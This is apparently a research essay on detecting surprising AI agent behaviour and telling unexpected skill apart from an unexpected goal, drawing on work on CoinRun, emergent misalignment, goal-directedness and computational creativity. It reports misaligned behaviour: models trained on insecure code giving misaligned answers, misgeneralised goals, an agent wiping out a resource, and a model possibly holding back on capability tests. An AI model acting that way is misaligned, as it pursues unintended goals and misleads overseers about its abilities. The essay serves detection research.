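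Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing test, and the (better) Lovelace test*, wanted a test of origination that a program could not pass by trickery. An agent passes their Lovelace test if its designer cannot explain how it produced its output, provided that the output was not a fluke. Mark Riedl, who later proposed a replacement, objected that the original test has no clear or measurable parameters, as R&D World reported.

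A more basic difficulty with using the Lovelace test here is that whether designers can explain a behavior afterwards is a poor guide to whether they expected it. The people who build a chess program may be unable to explain its moves and still be confident that it will win. An agent that reliably fetches coins by means nobody understands has at least some claim to pass the test, while the wall run fails because the designer can explain it after remembering where the coins were.

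### Recording expectations beforehand

Ronald and colleagues mention a stricter version of their test, in which the observer writes down what they expect before the system runs. Many designers already do something like this when they write a specification. Ronald and Sipper describe a cart that delivers mail in an office. The client wants it to visit certain areas on every round, not get stuck, and leave people room to pass. These requirements are in L2, the language of behaviour, so anyone can compare them with what the cart does. But a specification records what the client wants, and designers sometimes expect a system to break it.

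A forecast records what the designer expects, and adding probabilities makes the surprise measurable. Before the test, the designer of a CoinRun agent might write down a 90% chance that it takes the coin, 4% that it dies on the way, 1% that it goes to the wall, and 5% for anything else. The wall run then has a surprisal of 6.6 bits. The "anything else" entry is useful because it gives a surprisal of 4.3 bits to behaviour that the designer had not imagined.

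The best-known attempt to record expectations about a real surprise in AI concerned emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues announced in early 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that users had not asked for, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes chose leading Nazis. About 6% of its answers were misaligned on the questions fixed in advance, and about 20% on a selection of eight questions.

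Evans told the podcast AXRP (2025) that the group had found this more or less by accident. They were studying whether models can describe their own behaviour, and the models trained on insecure code rated themselves low on alignment. Betley wondered whether these ratings were accurate and asked the models some unrelated questions. In the supplement to their later *Nature* paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the group wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour.

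Before publishing, the group surveyed researchers who did not know the results and found that the results were not what they expected. Evans described this to 80,000 Hours as "a little survey". When the paper came out, a number of people on Twitter said that they had expected the result all along, and Evans could point to the survey. *on emergent misalignment*, a commentary on the episode, says that most of these people were misreporting what they used to think. Memory is a poor measure of surprise, because a result starts to look obvious once someone has understood it.

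The survey had to come after the experiment, because until then nobody knew what to ask. Such polls can confirm that a finding is surprising only after somebody has made it. Still, running an experiment, keeping the result quiet and then asking people to predict it takes few resources, and any laboratory could do it with its own staff.

The forecast also has to specify the system it covers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-source models, with the effect concentrated in the largest. A researcher who had predicted no broad change would have been wrong about GPT-4o but right about most of these 12 models.

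Some researchers now collect forecasts from language models instead. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes an "auditor" model, Claude Opus 4.8, that reads a whole training dataset and predicts up to four ways in which training on it would change a model's behaviour. A judge, also Opus 4.8, compares each prediction with the trained model's behaviour and gives it 1 for a strong match, 0.5 for a partial match, 0.2 for a weak match and 0 for no match. The dataset's surprisingness is one minus the highest of these scores.

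In a second version, three other models each choose the likely behaviour from a list of eight. The prompt states that every dataset produces its behaviour, and there is no "none of the above" option because auditors chose it too often in an early experiment. This version is easier to score, but an auditor can recognise a behaviour in the list that it would never have thought of. Designers have no such list, so the open version is closer to their situation.

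Forecasts of this kind can be right about the direction of a change but far off about its size. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method for predicting unintended behaviour before training. In one task, the method predicted that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct would show the behaviour 23.2% of the time, but after training it did so 63.4% of the time. A designer who relied on the forecast would have been warned of the behaviour but still surprised by how strong it was. Searching the data for keywords had predicted nothing. For a smaller model, the forecast took about 7 minutes on one processor, compared with 42 for the training.

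### A language model as the observer

Designers cannot forecast every run of every agent, so a detector would probably need a model to stand in for them. The most developed system of this kind comes from automated science. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that explores a dataset without a research question. It proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and looks for more hypotheses in the directions that have produced the most surprises. GPT-4o does this work and is also the observer whose surprise is measured.

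To find out what the model believes, the program asks it $n$ times whether the hypothesis is true and counts the "true" answers, $k_{\rm prior}$. It then shows the model the result of the test, asks another $n$ times, and counts again, $k_{\rm post}$. Each set of answers feeds into a Beta distribution, a curve that spreads belief over all the probabilities from 0 to 1. ${\rm Beta}(a,b)$ has its mean at $a/(a+b)$. The beliefs before and after are

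$${\rm Beta}(1+k_{\rm prior},\; 1+n-k_{\rm prior})$$

$${\rm Beta}(1+k_{\rm prior}+k_{\rm post},\; 1+(n-k_{\rm prior})+(n-k_{\rm post}))$$

and the divergence of the second from the first is the Bayesian surprise. A finding only counts as surprising if the mean also moves from one side of 0.5 to the other, or at least reaches it. This is the belief-shift condition. Without it, the program would collect rewards for making the model slightly surer of what it already thought. (Agarwal and colleagues call each such finding a "surprisal", which is a different use of the word from the one above.)

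The same procedure would work for a claim about an agent, such as "this agent will go to the coin wherever it is". Suppose a model outputs "true" 8 times out of 10 before it is given the test runs, and once out of 10 afterwards. The belief distribution shifts from Beta(9,3), with a mean of 0.75, to Beta(10,12), with a mean of 0.45. The result counts as surprising because the mean has crossed 0.5, and the Bayesian surprise is about 3.5 bits.

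The formulas can miss surprise when the observer starts out confident. Because the second distribution includes the answers from before the test, its mean falls to 0.5 or below only if $k_{\rm prior}+k_{\rm post}$ is no more than $n$. If all 10 of the model's answers were "true" before the test and only 1 of 10 was "true" afterward, the mean would be 0.55, and the program would record no surprise. A detector should not copy this part of the method, because designers are most confident about the things they have never thought to doubt.

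Agarwal and colleagues ran the program on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5 to 29% more surprises than rival search methods. All the methods used the same measure and the same model, so this result only compares how well they search. The human ratings matter more here. Three annotators with master's degrees or doctorates in science or engineering judged each hypothesis, and 67% of the program's surprises also surprised them.

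When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o directly whether each hypothesis was surprising, and searched for those it said were, the figure was only 11%. Measuring a model's change in belief therefore works much better than asking it about surprise. Even then, about a third of the alarms would be false by human judgment. The annotators saw hypotheses that the program had already selected, so their ratings do not show how many it missed that humans would have found surprising.

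The program also asked for the model's belief about each hypothesis without mentioning what earlier tests had shown, so it could repeatedly count the same discovery as a surprise when it was worded differently. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), experts looked at hypotheses alongside the five most similar earlier ones and their results. They judged that 29.54% of the program's surprises in neuroscience (13 of 44) and 25% in social science (8 of 32) substantially followed from its earlier discoveries. These samples are small, but the problem is clearly not rare.

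To fix this, the follow-up showed the model related findings before asking what it believed. Showing it the 25 most similar findings cut the number of surprises by about 37%. Showing it every earlier finding removed fewer surprises and, in longer runs, used more than eight times as much text. The reminders also sometimes misled the model, so that hypotheses that had not been surprising before now counted as surprises. The follow-up also replaced the belief-shift condition with a simpler rule that counts any change of at least 0.3 in the average answer, which happens to fix the problem with confident observers.

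Anyone building a detector would have to decide what its observer remembers. If the observer keeps no memory between runs, it will report the wall run as surprising every time. If it remembers every run the agent has made, it may come to expect the wall before any person has looked at the records, and then it will report nothing. The observer's memory should match the designer's, so it should include only the records the designer has read.

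The observer model's knowledge should also match the designers', since a model can know either too little or too much. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reported the result in its title on a benchmark called BrainBench. An observer that predicts better than the designers will assign low surprise to things that would astonish them. This mismatch is the more worrying one for safety, because nothing gets flagged. The model's better predictions could be useful if it made them in advance and the designers read them.

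Language models are still inconsistent at predicting the results of machine-learning experiments. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, carried them out, and asked five models to predict how each change would affect the program's score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in the results ($R^2 = 0.49$). Its $R^2$ also varied widely by task, from 0.94 for spotting toxic comments to 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

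All five models underestimated large changes. When the real effect was two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 and the weakest model about 0.5. A model with this bias will rate most large effects as surprising, including those an experienced engineer would have expected. The bias is regular enough that a designer could correct for it, but only after collecting some forecasts from the people the model is supposed to represent. The designers and the model could each record their probabilities for a sample of runs before seeing the outcomes. Where those probabilities differ, the model's surprise does not yet measure the designers' surprise.

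## Telling surprising ability from a surprising goal

With a recorded forecast, a designer can measure how surprising a run was, but the shortcut run and the wall run would both score high. *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*, two 2008 blog posts by the AI safety writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, point out that people can often predict where a capable agent will end up but not how it will get there. This gives a rule of thumb for telling the two runs apart. A surprising route to an expected end suggests an unknown ability, while an unexpected end suggests a different goal.

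### Unpredictable moves and predictable wins

Yudkowsky, a weak chess player, imagines a game against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. Anyone who could predict each of Kasparov's moves could play as well as Kasparov by making the same ones. A weak player can't do that, but can still predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose friend is driving them to the airport doesn't know which way the car will turn next, but confidently expects to get there. That prediction depends on beliefs about both the friend's goal (getting the visitor to their flight) and the friend's ability (planning well enough and knowing the city).

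One reader objected in the comments on *Belief in Intelligence* that nobody can calculate a pinball's path either, yet everyone knows that the ball will end up in the hole. Another gave the example of a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20°C by switching the heating on and off at times that nobody can predict. Both are right that a predictable end does not require intelligence. But if someone plugs the hole, the ball comes to rest somewhere else, whereas a driver with a destination would go around a closed road. The thermostat is a harder case because it does have a goal in the sense that matters to a designer, since "keep the room at 20°C" predicts what it will do in different weather.

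Surprise at individual moves is not enough to show ability. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary chess opponent called RYK, for "Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov". For every position, he writes down the probability of each move that Kasparov might make, and a computer picks moves at random with those probabilities. His forecast for RYK is therefore identical to his forecast for Kasparov on every turn, and a move with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 6.6 bits from either opponent. Yet he would expect to lose to Kasparov and beat RYK easily, because a move he thought unlikely is probably a strong one if Kasparov chose it and a blunder if RYK did.

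*Vingean uncertainty*, a later article that makes the same argument about the chess computer Deep Blue, explains the difference. Deep Blue plays the move that it rates highest, so if it plays one that the observer thought unlikely, it must have rated that move above every other, including the observer's favourite. It may have found a flaw in the favourite, but the move it chose probably also has merits that the observer missed. A random player's choice gives no such information. The observer needs to see how the game ends, or know something about the player beforehand, to tell brilliance from blundering.

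Even successful surprises are weak evidence of an agent's general ability. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that an AI might be less competent than people overall and still be unpredictable, because it searches among strategies that people find hard to explore. The shortcut run shows that the agent can take this shortcut, but it may show little else about the agent's ability.

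### Accidents, side effects and subgoals

An unexpected outcome can also be an accident. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a doctor who operates to cure a patient, who then dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. Similarly, when a CoinRun agent falls into lava on its way to the coin, the fall does not show that reaching the lava was its goal.

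Repeating the run helps identify accidents. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) separate an AI's errors into bias, which recurs from run to run, and variance, the scatter between runs. They call the fraction of the error due to variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the coin is at square 2 of a corridor and the error is the squared distance from it. An agent that always stops at square 9 has an incoherence of 0. One that stops equally often at squares 1 and 3 is right on average, so its incoherence is 1. An agent that stops at square 9 half the time and at the coin otherwise has an incoherence of 0.5.

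Hägele and colleagues found that the effect of model size on incoherence varied between experiments, and they doubt that making models larger will be enough to eliminate it. They expect AI systems to cause "industrial accidents" more often than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, the unexpected outcomes that a detector flags will often have no goal behind them. Consistent errors do not prove a goal either, because an agent that cannot jump a gap will stop in front of it every time.

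Side effects are harder to recognise, since they can recur whenever the agent does its job. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a formal definition of intention that excludes them. One of its examples is a man who destroys Alice's car as a side effect of what he is trying to do. A designer could test for side effects by rearranging the surroundings. If an agent tramples some flowers every time it fetches a coin, the designer can move the flowers off its route. An agent that then goes straight to the coin was probably not after the flowers. (The trampling may still matter. Lawyers have a notion of indirect intent, which includes side effects that were almost certain.)

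According to *The Reasons that Agents Act*, an agent that intends a final outcome also intends its subgoals, the intermediate outcomes that help to bring it about. If an agent needs a key to open a door and the recording stops when it picks up the key, the designer might think it wanted the key for its own sake.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making a key useless. The agent, OpenAI's open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B, moved around a grid towards a target square. When a locked door blocked the way, it collected the key and reached the target in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. In another grid, where one of two equally short routes had a useless key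 on it, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the target in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grid with no key.

The key was mostly, but not entirely, a subgoal. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions do not always suppress this association. A designer would struggle to tell whether this is a second goal or a bad habit, but can assign probabilities to the competing explanations instead of forcing each run into one category.

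### Calculating the two surprises separately

To do this, the designer needs beliefs about two things: the agent's goal $g$ and its skill, or capability, $c$. After a run $\tau$, Bayes' theorem updates them together:

$$P(g,c \mid \tau) = \frac{P(\tau \mid g,c)\,P(g,c)}{P(\tau)}$$

Adding up the result over all levels of skill gives the new beliefs about goals, and adding it up over all goals gives the new beliefs about skill. Each set of beliefs then has its own Bayesian surprise:

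$$S_{\rm goal} = \sum_g P(g \mid \tau)\log_2\frac{P(g \mid \tau)}{P(g)}, \qquad S_{\rm skill} = \sum_c P(c \mid \tau)\log_2\frac{P(c \mid \tau)}{P(c)}$$

These formulas make the working labels exact. Goal surprise is $S_{\rm goal}$, capability surprise is $S_{\rm skill}$, and one run can produce both.

Suppose the designer is 95% sure that the agent fetches coins and thinks there is a 5% chance that it heads for walls. They also think there is a 10% chance that the agent is highly skilled, whatever its goal. (These starting beliefs differ slightly from those in the earlier example.) The designer then estimates how likely each run would be in each case:

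| Goal and skill | Prior probability | Probability of shortcut run | Probability of wall run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, low skill | 0.855 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Coin, high skill | 0.095 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Wall, low skill | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Wall, high skill | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

A coin-fetching agent with low skill gets 0.07 for the wall run because it sometimes misses the coin and ends at the wall. A highly skilled wall-seeker gets only 0.28 because it would usually find a faster route than the familiar moves in the recording.

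Multiplying each prior by the matching probability and adding the results gives the overall probability of the shortcut run:

$$0.0171 + 0.0665 + 0.00045 + 0.00005 = 0.0841$$

Its surprisal is therefore 3.57 bits. The two coin rows supply 0.0836 of the total, so the probability that the agent fetches coins rises from 95% to 99.4%. The two high-skill rows supply 0.06655, which raises the probability of high skill from 10% to 79%. The Bayesian surprise about goals is

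$$0.994\log_2\frac{0.994}{0.95} + 0.006\log_2\frac{0.006}{0.05} \approx 0.05 \text{ bits}$$

and the same calculation for skill gives 1.92 bits.

The wall run has an overall probability of 0.1027 and a surprisal of 3.28 bits. The probability that the agent heads for walls rises from 5% to 41%, while the probability of high skill falls from 10% to 2%.

| Measure, in bits | Shortcut run | Wall run |
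|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 3.57 | 3.28 |
| Bayesian surprise, goal and skill together | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| Bayesian surprise about the goal | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian surprise about skill | 1.92 | 0.07 |

Both measures of total surprise rank the harmless shortcut run first. Surprise about the goal reverses the order, and by a wide margin. (The combined Bayesian surprise slightly exceeds the sum of the separate ones, because the designer's beliefs about goal and skill are no longer independent after the run.)

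Goal surprise does not show whether the expected goal became more or less likely. The 0.05 bits from the shortcut run, for example, should reassure the designer, because that run made the expected goal more likely. The designer also needs to look at the new probabilities. After one wall run, they should still think it more likely than not that the agent's goal is to fetch coins, but after a second, the probability that its goal is to reach walls would be about 90%.

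The result also depends heavily on the estimates in the table. If the designer thought an unskilled coin-fetcher would end at the wall 30% of the time instead of 7%, the wall run would raise the probability of the wall goal to only 14%, and the goal surprise would fall from 0.83 bits to 0.08.

### Goals that are not on the list

The calculation can go badly wrong if the agent's real goal is missing from the table. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied the problem with robots that infer what a person wants. Their robot considers several possible objectives $\theta$, each with a cost $C_\theta(\tau)$ for every trajectory, and assumes that the person is more likely to choose cheaper ones:

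$$P(\tau \mid \theta,\beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta C_\theta(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{-\beta C_\theta(\tau')}}$$

The number $\beta$ is roughly a measure of the person's skill. When $\beta$ is zero, the person acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows, their actions come closer to the best ones for $\theta$. The robot infers $\theta$ and $\beta$ together.

The robot was learning to move cups from a shelf to a table. The objectives it could consider were efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When a simulated person perfectly demonstrated keeping the cup near the table, the robot identified the objective and gave the most weight to the highest available value of $\beta$. A real person's less tidy demonstration led it to the same objective with a somewhat lower $\beta$. Another simulated person perfectly demonstrated keeping the cup away from their body, which was not on the robot's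 list. The robot then spread its belief almost evenly over all the objectives and gave the most weight to the lowest values of $\beta$, which means it interpreted perfect pursuit of an unlisted goal as nearly random behaviour.

A designer watching an agent can make the same mistake. Suppose a CoinRun agent efficiently reaches a ladder that the designer has never considered as a goal. The designer might expect an unskilled agent to end up at the ladder 5% of the time and a skilled one 0.1% of the time, whether its goal is coins or walls. The surprisal is 4.5 bits, more than for either of the other runs, but the goal surprise is zero. The designer's probability that the agent is highly skilled falls from 10% to 0.2%, so the designer concludes that the agent is clumsy, even though it is good at reaching the ladder.

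Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot raise a flag when $\beta$ is low under every objective. A designer could likewise treat apparent incompetence under every listed goal as a warning and look for unlisted ones. This can fail when a listed goal explains the behaviour fairly well and the rest looks like noise. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as the list becomes more expressive. They think only much more human input could then expose the mismatch, since each action may fit some listed objective even if no single objective fits them all.

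### Old goals that new skills reveal

A goal can also be invisible until the agent is good enough to pursue it. Shah and colleagues showed this with an agent that earned reward for chopping down trees and never stopped learning. Trees grew back faster when more were left, so the best policy was to chop sparingly when trees were scarce. At first the agent acted at random, rarely chopped anything and usually had about 10 trees around it. As it improved, it cleared all the trees in most of the 256 copies of the environment. It then earned almost no reward for a long time before learning to keep six to nine trees standing most of the time. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent permanently eliminated them.

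While the agent was clumsy, "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" both required it to get better at chopping. A designer weighing these two goals would have had almost no goal surprise from the early runs, however many they watched. Seeing no problems at low skill is therefore weak evidence about what the agent will do at high skill. Whether the early agent already had the greedy goal is also debatable, because its behaviour fitted many goals.

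When the trees disappeared, the designer would have learned about both the agent's new ability and its goal. Someone who attributed the event to ability alone would have missed the goal. A large capability surprise is a good reason to test the agent's goals again, even if the run looked harmless.

### Failure and indifference

An agent may go past a coin because collecting it is not its goal or because it cannot detect it. The wall run leaves both possibilities open, so the 0.07 in the table is especially important. Shah and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is capable of the intended task. They provisionally treat an agent as capable if it can quickly learn to do the task well, for example with a better prompt or a little extra training. When they flipped the agent's view upside down in their experiment with coloured spheres, it got stuck near the top of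 the map. They treat this as a failure of capability rather than goal misgeneralisation.

In their maze experiments, Brown and Young also recorded how often an agent reached neither object within 200 steps, which distinguishes failure to reach anything from a preference for the other object.

Sometimes an agent acts sensibly on a mistaken picture of its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network to reconstruct the map of the grid from their agent's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches must be luck, since the agent has only four possible moves, and the researchers could not reliably change its behaviour by altering the activity they had decoded. Still, many of the moves that seemed not to serve the agent's goal may have been mistakes about where things were.

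Behaviour alone can never fully establish whether a surprising result came from an agent's ability or its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function $R$ combined with a planner $p$, which turns rewards into a policy, $p(R) = \pi$. They prove that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$.

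An agent that runs to the wall might therefore want to do so and plan well. It might want the opposite and always choose the worst action for getting it. Or it might want nothing and follow a fixed routine. These explanations fit equally well even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest one does not help, because the fixed routine is among the simplest, and wanting the opposite and planning badly is about as simple as wanting to run to the wall and planning well. The observer therefore has to add assumptions about how agents plan. The designer's table already does this by giving the wall run a probability of 0.90 under the wall goal, which assumes that agents tend to get what they want.

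This is less serious for a designer while the agent stays the same, because the three explanations then predict the same behaviour. If more training makes the agent a better planner, their predictions differ, because the agent with the opposite reward would start avoiding the wall. So the designer needs to separate goal from skill mainly when skill is likely to change, and can make the assumptions less arbitrary by measuring skill separately.

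### How much of its ability an agent uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did this for eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula compares the agent's average score, $A$, with the average score from random actions, $A_0$, and with the best average score that the agent's measured capability would allow, $A_{\rm best}$:

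$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{A - A_0}{A_{\rm best} - A_0}$$

A score of 1 means the agent used its ability fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. An agent with little ability can still score 1.

The models worked with three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. There were four main tasks:

- Information gathering: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings had random errors of about 10%.
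- Cognitive effort: divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, and state the answer.
- Plan and execute: do the same but also build the towers, with a 20% chance that any action went wrong and a 20% chance of an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia after each step.
- Combined: build the two equal towers without being told the heights.

The researchers also tested the skills that each task required, such as estimating one block's height. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask for each number of blocks. To find out what a model could have achieved in the tower task, they took the real heights, added errors drawn from the model's height estimates and picked the pair that then looked tallest. They repeated this simulation 10,000 times.

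Suppose random pairs average 15 cm, a model would average 16.8 cm if it fully used its measuring ability, and its actual towers average 15.9 cm. Its goal-directedness is then $0.9/1.8 = 0.5$.

Most models did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and the combined task, though the gap was too small to be certain. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and then built a poor tower anyway.

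Goal-directedness also differed from performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, so they scored lower for goal-directedness. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on the same task but scored very high for goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Longer conversations did not fully explain the shortfall, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation.

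Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, and telling it that the answer did not matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its measured ability. The tests date from March and April 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current models, but the method applies to any model.

The score helps a designer tell an agent that lacks an ability from one that doesn't fully use it, but it doesn't show why an agent does less than it can. Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt, and they note that training may also have taught models to keep their outputs short or finish quickly, which conflicts with careful measuring. A model with a more worrying goal of its own could get the same low score.

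The method also assumes that the agent makes a full effort on the subtasks. Suppose the model in the example above also held back on the measuring test, so that it appeared able to build towers of only 16 cm. Its measured goal-directedness would then be 0.9 instead of 0.5, even though its towers were no taller.

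## Value scores and systems that change their own standards

The goal-directedness score works only because somebody has already decided what counts as doing well, such as building a taller tower. Researchers in computational creativity have to make the same decision when they measure value, the last of Boden's three criteria. Their choice limits what a low value score can reveal about an agent's goal.

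### Scoring value

*Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (Ritchie, 2007) proposed 18 criteria for judging a program by its output alone. The criteria use two ratings between 0 and 1, which normally come from people. Typicality is how clearly an item belongs to the kind of thing the program should produce, and quality is how good an example it is. For instance, the judges of JAPE, a program that generates jokes, assessed whether each item was a joke and how funny it was. Some criteria also compare the output with the "inspiring set", the examples that guided the program's design.

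One criterion asks whether enough of the output is both untypical and good:

$$\frac{|\{x \in R : \mathrm{typ}(x) \le \beta,\ \mathrm{val}(x) \ge \gamma\}|}{|R|} > \theta$$

Here $R$ is the set of results, and someone must choose the thresholds $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\theta$. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2021) note in *Creativity and Machine Learning* that the results are very sensitive to these choices and that there is no obvious general way to make them.

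Suppose an agent's ten runs are eight ordinary trips to the coin, the shortcut run and the wall run. Quality is 1 if the agent took the coin and 0 otherwise, and typicality depends on how familiar the moves look. The shortcut run is untypical and good, so it counts towards the criterion above. The wall run lowers the average quality from 1 to 0.9, but it is typical and bad, and none of the 18 criteria singles out such items. This is reasonable because people don't usually look for creativity among ordinary-looking failures.

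*Using AI to Evaluate Creative Designs* (Maher and Fisher, 2012) uses measurements instead of ratings. It measures a product's novelty from its features and its value from its performance. Each score is the product's distance from similar products. The paper's example is the Bloom, a laptop that engineering students designed for easy recycling. It takes 2 minutes to disassemble, compared with 45 for each of six Apple laptops, and has a removable keyboard and trackpad. In performance, the Bloom was 2.167 from the centre of the Apple group, while no Apple laptop was more than about 0.05 away.

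Maher and Fisher acknowledge that distance does not show whether a design is better or worse than the others. A laptop that took 88 minutes to dismantle would be as far from the others on that attribute as the Bloom is. This matters less for a detector, which should flag both unusually good and unusually bad performance. A larger limitation is that people choose the attributes, and their choices differ. Someone who uses a laptop only for email may care about its weight and price and not know what processor speed is. Maher and Fisher add that probably nobody would have listed a removable keyboard as a feature before the Bloom, because existing laptops did not differ in that respect. Descriptions of an agent's behaviour have the same weakness, since people choose those attributes too.

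A third method in Franceschelli and Musolesi's survey adds up several performance variables. Suppose the designer awards 10 points for taking the coin and 2 for surviving. The table compares this with a standard that awards the 10 points for stopping at the wall instead.

| Run | Designer's standard | Wall standard |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut run | 12 | 2 |
| Wall run | 2 | 12 |
| Agent stands still | 2 | 2 |
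| Agent falls into lava | 0 | 0 |

The wall run gets the same low score as standing still by the designer's standard. That score shows that the agent did badly at what the designer wanted, but not whether it did well at something else. The wall standard separates the two runs, but this alone proves little, because anyone can invent a standard afterwards that gives a particular run full marks. The designer would have to show that the same standard also predicts what the agent does in new runs.

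One value measure in the survey, the Creativity Implication Network, needs no such points system. It arranges artworks by date and measures how similar they are. A work scores highly if it differs from earlier works and resembles later ones, a pattern used as a sign of influence. If a designer compared runs by where they ended, the first run to end at the wall would score highly as long as many later runs also ended there. Repetition would therefore raise that run's score, whereas in a novelty archive it makes the run look ordinary. But the method cannot properly score the latest runs, because there are no later runs to compare them with, and a new habit it finds might only be the system getting stuck.

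### Creative autonomy

A system might also judge its work by a standard that its programmers never supplied. Computational creativity has a term for this, "creative autonomy", with three conditions:

- Autonomous evaluation: the system can judge a creation without asking anyone else.
- Autonomous change: the system starts and guides changes to its standards without anyone telling it when or how.
- Non-randomness: neither its judgements nor its changes of standard are purely random.

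The system may still learn from other people. An apprentice who has absorbed a master's taste meets the first condition but not the second, and an apprentice who copies each change in the master's taste still fails the second. A system with only one critic may not qualify either, because the critic could keep prodding it until it adopted the standards the critic wanted. Several critics with conflicting opinions would make such steering harder, although this is a conjecture.

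The CoinRun agent acquired a goal its designers did not intend, even though it lacks creative autonomy. Part of its network estimates future reward independently, but those estimates change only during training, driven by the designers' reward. A music program could develop its standards by itself and still arrive at ones its programmers had predicted. Creative autonomy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for goal surprise. It mainly affects how long a test result stays valid, since a system that keeps revising its standards needs retesting.

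### A recipe program that forms new goals

Grace and Maher point out in *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity* that programs that generate and test candidates never adopt the goal of making something green or loud unless the programmer builds it into the objective. They looked for an alternative in research on human designers. In one study, architects kept finding unexpected features in their own sketches, which often led them to redefine the task.

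Grace and Maher (2015), in *Surprise-Triggered Reformulation of Design Goals*, built a program that does something similar with recipes. From an archive of about 130,000 recipes, they kept roughly 100,000, containing 321 different ingredients. The program represents each recipe as a set of ingredients, without amounts or instructions. It first forms expectations by training a neural network on which ingredients tend to occur together, so that it can estimate the probability of one ingredient given others.

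The program then looks for surprising combinations. For an ingredient $f$ in the company of other ingredients $c$, the surprise is

$$s(f \mid c) = \log_2 \frac{P(f)}{P(f \mid c)}$$

(The paper prints this with the opposite sign, but its examples fit this version.) If the other ingredients make $f$ half as likely, the surprise is 1 "wow", a unit introduced by Itti and Baldi. In a recipe for chocolate bacon cupcakes, finding bacon with sugar, butter and cocoa had a surprise of 10.8 wows, so bacon was about 1,800 times less likely to appear with those ingredients than in recipes generally.

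Next, the program turns the surprise into a goal in one of three ways. It can look for other recipes that combine bacon, sugar, butter and cocoa, recipes in which bacon is surprising for any reason, or recipes in which anything is surprising alongside sugar, butter and cocoa. The new goal replaces the program's general preference for novelty while it generates more recipes. The three goals led to a rye bread with coffee and bacon, a pasta dish with bacon, pecans and vodka, and a sweet potato casserole with coconut and cocoa. Grace and Maher chose each of these from the three most surprising of 100 results and named the dishes themselves.

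The experiment did not measure value, so the quality of the pasta recipes is unknown. In the full model, a system has separate goals for novelty and value, and surprise changes only the novelty goals. This is a much smaller change than the word "goal" might suggest, because the program searches for new things but keeps the same standard for a good recipe.

The program stores each goal explicitly and uses it to direct the search, which is useful to a designer. A log could record which recipe triggered the change, when it happened and what the program searched for next. The programmer knows in advance that the program will form three kinds of goals, but not what their subjects will be, such as bacon. The program's surprise could also serve as an early warning that its goal is about to change.

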